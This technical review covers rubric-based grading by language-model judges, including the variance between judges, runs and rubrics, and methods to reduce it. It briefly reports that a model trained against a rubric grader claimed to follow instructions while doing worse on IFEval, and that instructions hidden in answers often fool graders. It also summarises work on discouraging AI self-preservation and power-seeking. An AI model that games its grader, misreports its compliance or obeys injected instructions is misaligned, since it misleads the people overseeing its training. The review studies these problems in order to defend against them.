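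Rules can cover too much or too little because their content is fixed in advance. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, but permits 29 in thick fog. Similarly, the item "names condensation" fails the pupil with the food colouring and passes one who uses the word without understanding it.

Kaplow distinguishes timing from how detailed a law is, both in that article and in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). The distinction is useful for rubrics too. "Under 500 words" is a very simple rule. A judge that starts from "the worksheet should be safe" and derives ten exact requirements while reading is applying a standard, even though its final list is detailed.

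Kaplow compares the cost of working out a law's content in advance with the cost of working it out in each case. By the same reasoning, writing fixed items should be more worthwhile for an examination in which 10,000 pupils answer one question than for a benchmark with 10,000 questions that each system answers once.

The comparison with law is limited because courts usually follow earlier decisions, which makes the meaning of a standard more settled over time. A judge model normally grades each answer without any record of how it interpreted "clear" in earlier ones.

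### Specific and general principles for training

Some of the best-known work on judging from principles comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's feedback replaces some human feedback. A written list of principles, the constitution, guides that model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how general such a list could be.

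They wanted to discourage five traits in an AI assistant: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, insistence on its own identity, and a tendency to take risks. Their method had these steps:

1. A model wrote questions likely to bring out the traits.
2. Another model wrote two responses to each question.
3. A feedback model saw the question, both responses and one principle drawn at random, and chose the better response without writing out any reasoning.
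4. The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities for the two options to train a preference model, which gives a score to any single response.

The specific constitution had four principles for each trait. The general one had nine, all variations on the idea that the response should be good for humanity. Under one of them, the grader had to judge which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

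One comparison varied only the principles and kept the questions and responses the same. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on statements about an AI's identity, where the preference model chose the harmless response only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. Broad principles naturally have this weakness, since a judge can't derive a requirement that doesn't clearly follow from them.

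With a wider range of questions, a preference model trained using general principles recognised ordinary harmful replies better than one trained on human feedback about harmlessness. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular traits.

The general principles seemed to work on the traits only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The feedback model, which read the principles, had 175 billion parameters in every condition. The researchers varied the size of the preference model, which learned from the feedback model's choices, so the result doesn't show that only a strong judge can apply broad principles. The specific principles also worked much better at 175 billion parameters than at 52 billion, so the traits themselves may be hard for smaller models to recognise.

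Kundu and colleagues worry mainly that a general principle leaves its interpretation to the model. How the model interprets "good for humanity" then depends on its training data and probably varies with language, culture and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how developers guide models, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people use the system. In grading, such a bias would make scores less valid even if several judges agreed closely, because judges trained on similar data could share it.

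Later researchers tried other ways of choosing the principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes a project that let the public vote on guidelines for a constitution, a method for inferring principles from people's existing preferences between answers, and a tool that helps people write principles for chatbots.

### Principles written for each question

A judge can also write its own principles for each question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM to do this. The model reads a question and one or more responses, writes principles that suit them, critiques each response using those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10.

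Before training it, they checked whether principles helped two existing models choose the better response. These are the percentages correct on a set of difficult conversational questions:

| Judge | No principles | Principles it wrote itself | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

On a second set, about following instructions, the self-written principles slightly lowered both scores, and the filtered ones raised them by less than two points. GPT-4o had written the filtered principles, and the researchers kept only those that led to scores matching the known correct choice. No grader would have that advantage on a new question, and even with it GPT-4o gained less than two points on either set.

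Training made the principles more useful. Liu and colleagues rewarded the model when its scores matched the known correct result. For a group of responses, this meant giving the best one the highest score. The trained model averaged 69.9 across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that didn't generate principles.

DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time, so a rerun changes the rubric as well as the judgement. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since different principles may reflect different points of view. With random sampling, a single run averaged 67.9, and adding up the scores from eight runs raised this to 70.6. But a single run without random sampling got 69.9, so most of the gain from adding up scores only made up for the loss from sampling. The eight combined runs beat the single run without sampling by 0.7 points with generated principles and by 0.5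 without them, so variety in the principles seems to have added little.

### What happens when judges have more discretion

The most direct evidence on how discretion affects variance comes from wargaming. A referee, or adjudicator, decides whether each player's action succeeds, usually without a correct answer to consult. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) replayed 378 actions from nine scripted games, changing the adjudicator but keeping the dice rolls the same.

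In these games, a player states an action's chance of success and gives arguments for and against it. The adjudicator turns these into a difficulty and a modifier. The player rolls a 20-sided die, and the action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. The game's own rules set the difficulty with this formula, rounded to a whole number:

difficulty = (100 − stated chance in percent)/5 + 1

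Epstein compared four methods that differ in who sets the difficulty:

| Method | Who decides | Equivalent in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | A fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-Rigid | The rulebook, but a judge model may adjust the result and must give a reason | A rubric the judge may adjust |
| Free | A judge model alone | Holistic grading |
| Estimative | Four judge models, using their median view | A panel of judges |

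In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the difficulty at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Under the Free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Two judges can use the same discretion very differently. Under Semi-Rigid, both had instructions to start from the rulebook and adjust where the arguments justified it. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of rulings and Claude Opus 5 in 16.4%. Yet they disagreed on only about 8% of outcomes, because the difficulties they set differed by 1.3 points on average and one point changes the result for only one roll in 20.

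Epstein also divided up the variance in the chance of success that each ruling implied. This analysis used both judges under the Semi-Rigid and Free methods:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| The action | 34.0% |
| The method | 0.2% |
| The judge | 1.0% |
| Interaction of method and judge | 5.6% |
| Residual | 59.2% |

Overall, the two judges were similarly generous, and the two methods led to similarly generous rulings. The interaction arises because Gemini was more generous than Opus under Semi-Rigid (an average chance of 75%, against 71%) but harsher under Free (67% against 77%). The large residual includes real disagreements about particular actions as well as noise, because the analysis used only one ruling for each combination of action, method and judge.

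To measure the noise, Epstein had each judge rule on the same actions again. These are the percentages of outcomes that changed:

| Comparison | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus against Gemini | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Opus against Gemini, expected from noise alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

If the two judges differed only through noise, they would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with itself, on average. The last row estimates that rate. Opus and Gemini disagreed about 3 percentage points more often than that estimate under both methods, but nine games are too few to be sure this small excess is real.

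Discretion therefore mainly increased run-to-run variance. It also raised total disagreement between the two judges from 7.7% to 17.5%, but nearly all of the rise came from each judge becoming less consistent with itself. Someone who compared the judges without rerunning them could easily have concluded that they interpreted the situation differently.

The four-judge panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes rose by only eight, so the success rate would not have revealed the problem. Findings based on few rulings were also fragile. The count for one finding, based on 15 rulings, changed every time Epstein reran a judge, while the count for another, based on 190, changed in only one rerun.

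These results don't show that a checklist would be steadier than principles. A Semi-Rigid judge starts with a number from the rulebook, so Epstein expected it to vary less. A judge with a checklist gets no such number and has to interpret every item. Epstein has not tested whether the results apply to rubric grading. The study is a preprint about one exercise, and Epstein runs a consultancy that could benefit from wider use of these methods.

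The study also has no correct rulings to compare against, so the steadier method may not be the better one. The Rigid method is perfectly repeatable, but it bases the difficulty on the player's own claim, so a player who claims a 90% chance gets a difficulty of 3, however weak the plan.

### Hard rules first, principles second

A grader can use fixed requirements for essentials and principles for everything else. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built such a system, called ReVeR. One model reads the task and writes two kinds of criteria before seeing any answers. Hard rules are compulsory and score 0 or 1, while principles score from 0 to 100. A second model then judges each answer separately, and the scores combine as follows:

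score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores)/(101 × number of principles)

The principles can add at most 100/101, so they never make up for a missed hard rule. Suppose the Bunsen burner worksheet has two hard rules, on eye protection and length, and two principles, on accuracy and clarity. A plain worksheet meets both rules, gets 60 and 70 on the principles, and scores 2 + 130/202, or 2.64. A better-written one leaves out the goggles, gets 95 and 100 on the principles, and scores 1 + 195/202, or 1.97.

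This rule ranks answers without setting a pass mark. A developer could add one by requiring a score at least equal to the number of hard rules, since an answer reaches that score only if it meets every hard rule.

Under this design, one wrong verdict on a hard rule takes away a whole point, more than the principles can restore. To reduce such mistakes, ReVeR's judge can run a short program to check things like word counts. Such checks won't help if the first model turns a preference into a hard rule, which would make the grading strict in the wrong places, as a bad checklist does. In ReVeR's training data, rubrics averaged 4.9 criteria, and 56% of those were hard rules.

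Liu and Wang report that ReVeR, using 4-billion-parameter models, chose the preferred answer more often on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric-based systems that compare answers in pairs. Its advantage was clearest on instruction following. The systems also differed in their training data and in whether the judge could run programs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed.

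### Criteria for each pair of answers

ReVeR settles its criteria once it has seen the task. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, wait until the judge has seen the answers too. Their system, OpenRS, starts from a fixed text of general principles that explains how to write criteria, which ones to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences and turns the principles into weighted criteria that address them. It compares the answers on each criterion, giving a verdict *v* from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and the program combines the verdicts outside the judge:

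preference = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Separate programs can check exact requirements, such as a word limit, on each answer.

Jia and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. The scores are for RewardBench v2, a general benchmark of preferences between answers, and for a set of preferences in Chinese:

| Version | RewardBench v2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
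| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original principles, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

The wording of the fixed principles mattered most. Jia and colleagues had a model edit the principles repeatedly and kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human preferences. Finding good principles took a lot of labelled data in this study, even though broad principles may be short.

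Seeing the answers before choosing the criteria also helped, which seems to conflict with the reasoning behind ReVeR. Liu and Wang argue that criteria based on particular answers can overlook a requirement that all of those answers miss. If two worksheets both leave out eye protection, a judge looking for differences between them may never mention it. Both arguments can be right, because criteria based on differences suit a judge that only has to pick the better of two answers, while a judge deciding whether either is good enough needs criteria that come from the task.

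Changing the criteria for each pair could also produce inconsistent rankings. Answer A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on completeness.

### Choosing between fixed items and principles

Five conditions bear on the choice, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Condition | When to use fixed items | When to use principles | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of acceptable answers | Good answers share the same essentials | Good answers may take forms nobody foresaw | Mostly argument |
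| Strength of the judge | The judge lacks knowledge that the items supply | The judge knows the subject well | Experiments with mixed results |
| Cost of a missed requirement | High | Low | Experiment |
| Audit or appeal | People must be able to challenge a grade | The grades only support overall comparisons | Mostly argument |
| Training against the score | A program can check the requirement | Quality depends on judgement | Experiments on whole systems |

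It is plausible that broad principles work better when good answers vary widely, but there is little evidence for this. The medical studies' findings differ on how often checklists miss expertise, and the open-ended item that helped on Recon is a single example. Epstein proposes a more direct test by varying how specific a rubric is and including good behaviour that its author hadn't listed, such as an honest refusal. Wargaming practice suggests that with more specific rubrics, judges would agree more but recognise less of this behaviour.

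A longer rubric doesn't always help a weak judge. When Jia and colleagues ran OpenRS with a model of 8 billion parameters instead of 235 billion, its score on RewardBench v2 fell from 90.7 to 75.1. Most of the drop came from questions about following precise instructions, on which the smaller judge scored 26.9%, compared with 88.5% on safety. Repeating an instruction in a checklist won't help a judge that can't tell whether an answer follows it, though a program might be able to check that instead. In the earlier comparisons, longer rubrics helped some weak judges and hurt others, so a developer should test the judge they plan to use on answers with known grades.

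The advice about costly omissions has better support, because grading with hand-written items on Recon caught the missing findings that free-form verdicts missed. Only the important requirements need fixed items, as in ReVeR.

Fixed items are better when grades must be audited or appealed, because candidates can know the requirements in advance and challenge a particular verdict. With principles, they can challenge the judge's stated reasons, but those may not be what produced the score. The result of asking the same judge to look again could also depend on chance, given how often a second ruling changed the outcome under Epstein's Free method. With OpenRS, two candidates might also be graded on different criteria.

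A model trained against a grader's score can learn to exploit whatever the grader misses. When Liu and Wang trained models against several graders, the pairwise rubric grader that best predicted people's preferences produced a model that claimed to have followed its instructions but did worse on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, than it had before training. General principles can also leave something out. Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant against a preference model that had learned only from the good-for-humanity principles, with no data on helpfulness, and the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

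Jia and colleagues got better results by combining principles with programmed checks in OpenRS. With a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single learned score, the trained model averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks. Replacing the reward model with OpenRS raised the average to 71.3, while using the same general principles to score each answer separately gave 69.4. This supports checking exact requirements by program and leaving the rest to principles, but it doesn't show whether a good fixed checklist would have done as well.

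## Methods for reducing variance, and what they leave unchanged

A judge's grades will vary to some extent whether it works from fixed items or from principles. A developer can reduce the variation by averaging several gradings, standardizing how the judge applies the rubric, or rewording items that judges interpret differently. Which of these helps depends on whether the grades differ between runs, judges or rubrics.

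### Averaging over runs and judges

Suppose a task has scores from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04 between answers, 0.01 between judges and 0.01 between runs. The judges' part here includes both differences in strictness and disagreements about particular answers. If *J* judges each grade an answer *R* times and the developer averages the scores, then

reliability = answers' variance / (answers' variance + judges' variance/J + run variance/(J × R))

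| Gradings averaged | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one judge | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) | 0.67 |
| Three runs of one judge | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0033) | 0.75 |
| Unlimited runs of one judge | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) | 0.80 |
| One run of each of three judges | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0033 + 0.0033) | 0.86 |
| Three runs of each of three judges | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0033 + 0.0011) | 0.90 |

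More runs reduce only the run variance, so a single judge can never get above 0.80 on this task. Three judges running once each take as many calls as three runs of one judge, but they reduce both kinds of error. For a fixed number of calls, a panel is at least as reliable as repeated runs of one judge, provided the extra judges are as good as the original and their errors are independent.

The size of a panel's advantage depends on the task. The judges in Lin's examination study differed so little that a panel would have had almost nothing to correct. Under Epstein's Free method, most of the disagreement between the two judges came from each judge's inconsistency with itself, so rerunning one judge would have helped nearly as much as adding the other.

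Averaging a lenient judge with a strict one gives steadier scores, but not necessarily the right level of strictness. If the provider retires one of the two models, the panel's strictness will change.

### Errors that judges share

The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. If every judge makes the same mistake about an answer, averaging leaves the mistake in place. The variance figures don't show it, because an answer that every judge wrongly marks down looks the same as a worse answer.

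Suppose 0.01 of the 0.04 in the example comes from shared mistakes unrelated to quality, perhaps because all the judges mark down plain but correct writing. Then only 0.03 reflects real differences in quality.

| Gradings averaged | Reliability | Share of variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one judge | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three runs of one judge | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| One run of each of three judges | 0.86 | 0.64 |
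| One run of each of unlimited judges | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Two very large panels would agree perfectly with each other, but a quarter of the variance in each panel's scores would still be error.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that shared errors are common. It compares three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities instead of text. All five judged about 5,000 answer-item pairs that people had already labeled. On all seven datasets with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On one set of ratings of assistants' replies, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges but 0.31 between judges and human labels.

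To test for shared errors, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven datasets and checked how the three language models judged the same pairs. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% matched, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

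The 96.0% measures how often language models repeated the errors that Jev, a decision model, was surest about. It doesn't measure how often they repeated each other's errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated them 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh. Some of these may not be errors. Several people had rated the answers on six of the datasets, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those datasets.

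On essays by learners of English, people put 36.3% of ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. A panel of these judges would be consistently too strict. The gap may exist because the human raters followed conventions that the rubric's text left out. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers arrived at it after looking at the errors, and the Decider did not share the others' strictness on these essays.

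Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge. The researchers also simulated cascades, in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. With the three language models above, these cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data, which inflates the result. The main benefit of cascades was lower cost, since on most datasets a cascade matched the best language model for less than half the price.

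On RuVerBench, which excludes subjective items, the errors of leading models overlapped much less. Perhaps judges share errors mainly when an item depends on unwritten conventions. If so, a panel of judges will help most with clear items, which individual judges already grade well.

### Voting and abstention in Autorubric

A panel that judges yes/no items also needs a rule for combining its votes. Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, offers a majority vote, a weighted vote, a unanimous rule and an "any-vote" rule, under which one judge's yes is enough. The choice affects strictness as well as noise. Suppose three judges each get 5% of verdicts wrong, independently:

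| Rule | Met items wrongly failed | Unmet items wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Every judge must say yes | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| One yes is enough | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Only majority voting reduces both wrong passes and wrong fails. Requiring a unanimous pass might suit a safety item, where a wrong pass is the worse mistake, but it would be a bad choice for a long checklist that good answers already fail.

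The gains from ensembles can be much smaller in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch tested several settings on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations with six items each. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 60.4% of verdicts, and combining three or five of its runs added at most 1.1 percentage points. Doing the same with GPT-5.4 nano lowered its accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A majority vote of Gemini, GPT and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 57.1% of verdicts right, less than Gemini alone, although the panel's total scores were slightly closer to the reference scores.

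Each setting ran only once, so small differences could be chance. The test also measured only accuracy, so an ensemble could have made the grades steadier without the results showing it. Still, the test suggests that adding weaker judges to a panel for variety can do more harm than good.

Autorubric also lets a judge mark an item "cannot assess" when it lacks the information for a verdict. The developer can then skip the item, score it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. For example, if an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted items and fails one, and the judge can't assess the other two, the answer scores 0.88 if those two are skipped, 0.80 if they get half credit and 0.70 if they get zero.

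Abstention replaces some guesses with an admission of uncertainty, but it can also create a new difference between judges. If one judge abstains more readily than another and the program skips those items, the two will give different scores even where they would have agreed on every verdict. An answer could also score higher by being too vague for the judge to assess its weakest parts. Developers should therefore report how often each judge abstains.

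### Locking the rubric and checking the evidence

The RULERS method, first published in January 2026, tries to stop a judge from interpreting the rubric afresh each time it grades. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, the revised version of the paper, describe three phases:

1. **Lock the rubric.** A model turns the human rubric into a list of traits, a checklist for each trait, descriptions of the score levels and rules for what counts as evidence. The program saves this specification and uses it unchanged for every answer.
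2. **Judge with evidence.** The program splits the answer into sentences or paragraphs. For each checklist item, the judge gives 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites supporting text. The program then checks that the citations follow the evidence rules.
3. **Calibrate the scores.** The program uses answers that people have already graded, 200 in the main experiments, to convert the judge's results to the human scale.

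In the judging phase, the program adds up the verdicts for each trait and divides the total by the maximum possible. If an essay gets 2, 2, 1 and 0 on the four items about its use of sources, the result is 5/8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4.

Calibration first uses a regression to combine the trait scores and some measures of uncertainty into one number that predicts the human grade. It then converts that number to a human score by matching percentiles, so an essay whose number is higher than 70% of those in the calibration set gets the human score at the 70th percentile. This corrects for a judge that is too strict or bunches its scores in the middle of the scale.

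Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on four datasets, using four older models as judges. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. These are the quadratic weighted kappas for GPT-4o mini:

| Task | One direct score | One direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
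| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibrating the direct scores closed about a third of the gap to RULERS on the two essay datasets and just over half on the other two. The rest of the gap doesn't necessarily come from locking or evidence. RULERS gives the regression several trait scores, so the regression can learn how much people cared about each trait, whereas a direct score gives it only one number to adjust.

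Hong and colleagues also removed each phase in turn, and agreement with people fell on every dataset. On the argumentative essays, removing either locking or evidence lowered agreement from 0.71 to 0.68, but both drops are smaller than one standard error. These results are consistent with a small benefit from each phase but don't establish one.

The RULERS paper tested stability by reversing the order of the rubric's criteria and, separately, paraphrasing them. RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed relatively steady, while agreement tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the original rubric text. The difference was smaller on text written from structured data, where the rubric was already short and simple. This suggests RULERS is less sensitive to wording, but overall agreement can stay the same even when individual scores change. The judges also ran with random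 sampling turned off, so the experiments show little about run-to-run variance.

Locking a specification removes only the variation that arises after someone has chosen it. Hong and colleagues don't assume that the model would write the same specification twice, so two teams could start from the same human rubric, lock different checklists and each see stable grades. A team that drafts one rubric and locks it would not see the variation between drafts that Gerek and colleagues measured.

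In the evidence check, a program can confirm that a quoted passage exists but not that it means what the judge claims or deserves the credit, as Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading open-ended legal answers. A law student may state a rule only to reject it, and when an argument is missing, there is nothing to quote. Nagl also argues that fitting weights to human scores changes the grading standard, so an examiner should review and adopt the new weights.

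Fixing the points in advance can make human graders more consistent too. In one German mock examination covered by Nagl, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one. Different groups graded with and without the scheme, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that detailed criteria generally increase disagreement.

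### The choice of scale

A judge's scores can also change when only the scale changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks covering subjects such as moral choices, toxic language and summary quality. Raters could use fractions on every scale.

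Across all the items, the average human score and the average model score agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. The 0 to 100 scale came in between, and raters could give fractions, such as 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10, so the number of available scores doesn't explain the difference. People and models may use the numbers differently. For example, someone used to school marks might treat 5 out of 10 as a fail but 2.5 out of 5 as average.

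The students and the models each formed highly reliable panels on all three scales, so checking agreement within either group would not have revealed the problem. The best scale also differed between benchmarks, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items. A 0 to 5 scale is a reasonable default, but a developer with some human scores should test the alternatives on their own task.

In a larger test without human raters, Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The scores matched closely on tasks with fairly clear answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less closely on conversations and summaries. Some of the mismatch could be run-to-run noise, because the models ran with random sampling on. Even so, evaluations that use different scales may not be comparable, and a simple conversion won't necessarily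 fix that.

### Rewording the items that judges dispute

If judges disagree because an item is ambiguous, clearer wording should bring them together. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested a way of doing this without human labels. Their procedure has these steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate items.
2. Five judges apply every item to a small development set of answers and explain their verdicts.
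3. For each item, a program calculates how often pairs of judges disagree. It selects the most disputed items, up to five and never more than half of the items in that part of the rubric.
4. The editor rewrites each selected item once, after seeing the answers that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also adds an example that all five judges passed and one that all five failed.

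The judges were three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and conversational replies from the USR dataset.

Almost any edit might make judges agree more, especially one that adds examples, which had helped some judges in earlier experiments. Han and Kim therefore included a control in which the editor rewrote an equal number of items chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. They fixed their hypotheses and nine main tests before the evaluation. They recorded the plan in their own version-controlled files instead of an outside registry, and they list the changes they made later.

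A change in agreement between judges counted as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha changed by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval for that change excluded zero. The table gives the changes, with intervals in brackets. The measure of agreement with people differs by dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement between judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement between judges, compared with the random control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
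|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed items made the judges agree more with each other, but rewriting random items did not. This suggests that the judges had disagreed on items where wording mattered. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the interval allows for a small gain or a somewhat larger loss.

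Neither of the other datasets showed an effect that met the criteria. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the procedure edited only five of its 34 criteria, and those five applied to only 15% of the graded cases. Even if the edits had worked as well there as on SummEval, the overall change would probably have been only about 0.01.

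A likely reason for the SummEval result is that the editor could not know what the experts meant. Suppose a rubric asks for a "relevant" summary, and some judges think this means including every main point while others think it means leaving out minor ones. The editor can make the judges agree by choosing either meaning, but if the experts had the other one in mind, the judges' grades will move further from the experts' grades.

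In a planned secondary comparison, agreement with people was lower on all three datasets after editing the disputed items than after editing random ones. The differences were small (0.007 to 0.022), and every interval included zero, though barely for SummEval. They are still a reason not to revise a rubric solely to increase agreement between judges.

The rewording made some judges more consistent and others less so, which a developer who looked only at the panel's alpha would have missed. On SummEval, the share of repeated gradings that gave different scores fell from 24.6% to 21.4% for Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Flash-Lite, but it rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Opus and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Sonnet.

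The procedure also misses any item that all the judges misread in the same way. While testing the setup, Han and Kim found a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Haiku correctly explained that an answer consisting of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Luna also passed that answer. If every judge had made this mistake, there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

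Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous items, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those items should mean. Testing each edit on labelled answers, as the change-control gate does, would serve the same purpose.

### Dropping disputed items

A developer could also remove disputed items instead of rewriting them. According to Han and Kim, CalibratedRubric (2026) uses agreement between judges to estimate how measurable each item is, then removes the least measurable ones. They report that it raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, a set of answers to legal tasks.

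Both methods use the same signal, but only CalibratedRubric seems to have brought judges' grades closer to those of people, possibly because removing an item doesn't commit the judges to a meaning that human graders may not share. The datasets also differ, and one may have left more room for improvement. In JudgmentBench, as Nagl describes it, even practising attorneys barely recovered the intended order of the answers when scoring with the rubrics, but recovered it almost perfectly when comparing answers in pairs. Removing the noisiest items from rubrics like these could easily help. Comparing the two methods directly would require applying both to the same rubrics and answers.

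Filtering out disputed items can remove the qualities that matter most, because judges may disagree most about those. A rubric for legal advice might lose its item on whether the argument is persuasive and keep the one on whether the letter has a date. Its scores would then be steadier but measure less of what the client needs. Before deleting a disputed item, a developer should check whether any flawed answer fails only on that item.

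### Auditing a grader before use

These methods affect different parts of the variance, so a developer needs to know which part is large. Nagl proposes a set of safeguards for grading law examinations, and several of them work as a general audit. The full set is new, and Nagl treats its reliability in real examinations as an open question. A version for other tasks could go like this:

1. Grade some answers whose results are obvious. An empty answer and a copy of the question should score near zero, and a reference answer should score high. Padding an answer or adding an instruction to the grader should not raise its score.
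2. Choose a sample of real answers and grade each one several times with the same judge and rubric.
3. Repeat this with at least one other judge.
4. Repeat it with at least one other rubric written for the same task.
5. Report how much of the variance comes from answers, rubrics, judges and runs.
6. Compare the results with independent human verdicts, counting false passes and false fails separately.

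The instruction test is worth including because instructions hidden in answers often work against rubric-based graders. In a study Nagl cites, they succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average.

Suppose a developer has 60 answers, two judges and two rubrics, and runs every combination three times. This takes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 gradings. An invented result might look like this, with each interaction counted under the rubric or judge involved:

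| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.030 | 60% |
| Rubrics | 0.011 | 22% |
| Judges | 0.004 | 8% |
| Runs | 0.005 | 10% |

One grading has a reliability of 0.60. Running the same judge three times would raise it to 0.64, and running three different judges once each would raise it to 0.68. Grading once under each of two rubrics would raise it to 0.71 with only two calls. In this case the developer should work on the rubric before adding judges, and someone needs to decide which of the two rubrics better describes good work.

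The variance estimates for judges and rubrics are rough when there are only two of each. Two judges provide only one difference in average strictness, and adding a third could change the estimate. Disagreements about particular answers are easier to estimate because the sample has 60 answers. Reporting the difference in average strictness directly, alongside the variance shares, is therefore useful.

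Low variance isn't enough to approve a grader. In a Polish study that Nagl covers, a model judge had the examining committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis, yet it scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three. Running the same judge more times might well have produced similarly high scores.

The human verdicts must be independent for this comparison to work. People who can see an earlier grade tend to move towards it, so each grader should work without seeing the judge's score or another person's. One grader may also be too few. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. If the professors' errors were independent, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.76 (the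 square root of 0.58) with one professor, and at about 0.90 with the average of three.

Repeated runs show whether false fails come from strictness or from noise. Averaging can reduce the noise. If good answers fail under one rubric but pass under another, the developer can look for the item responsible.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. If 20 of the 60 answers are flawed and the grader passes none of them, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 14%. A developer who cares most about false passes should include more flawed answers.

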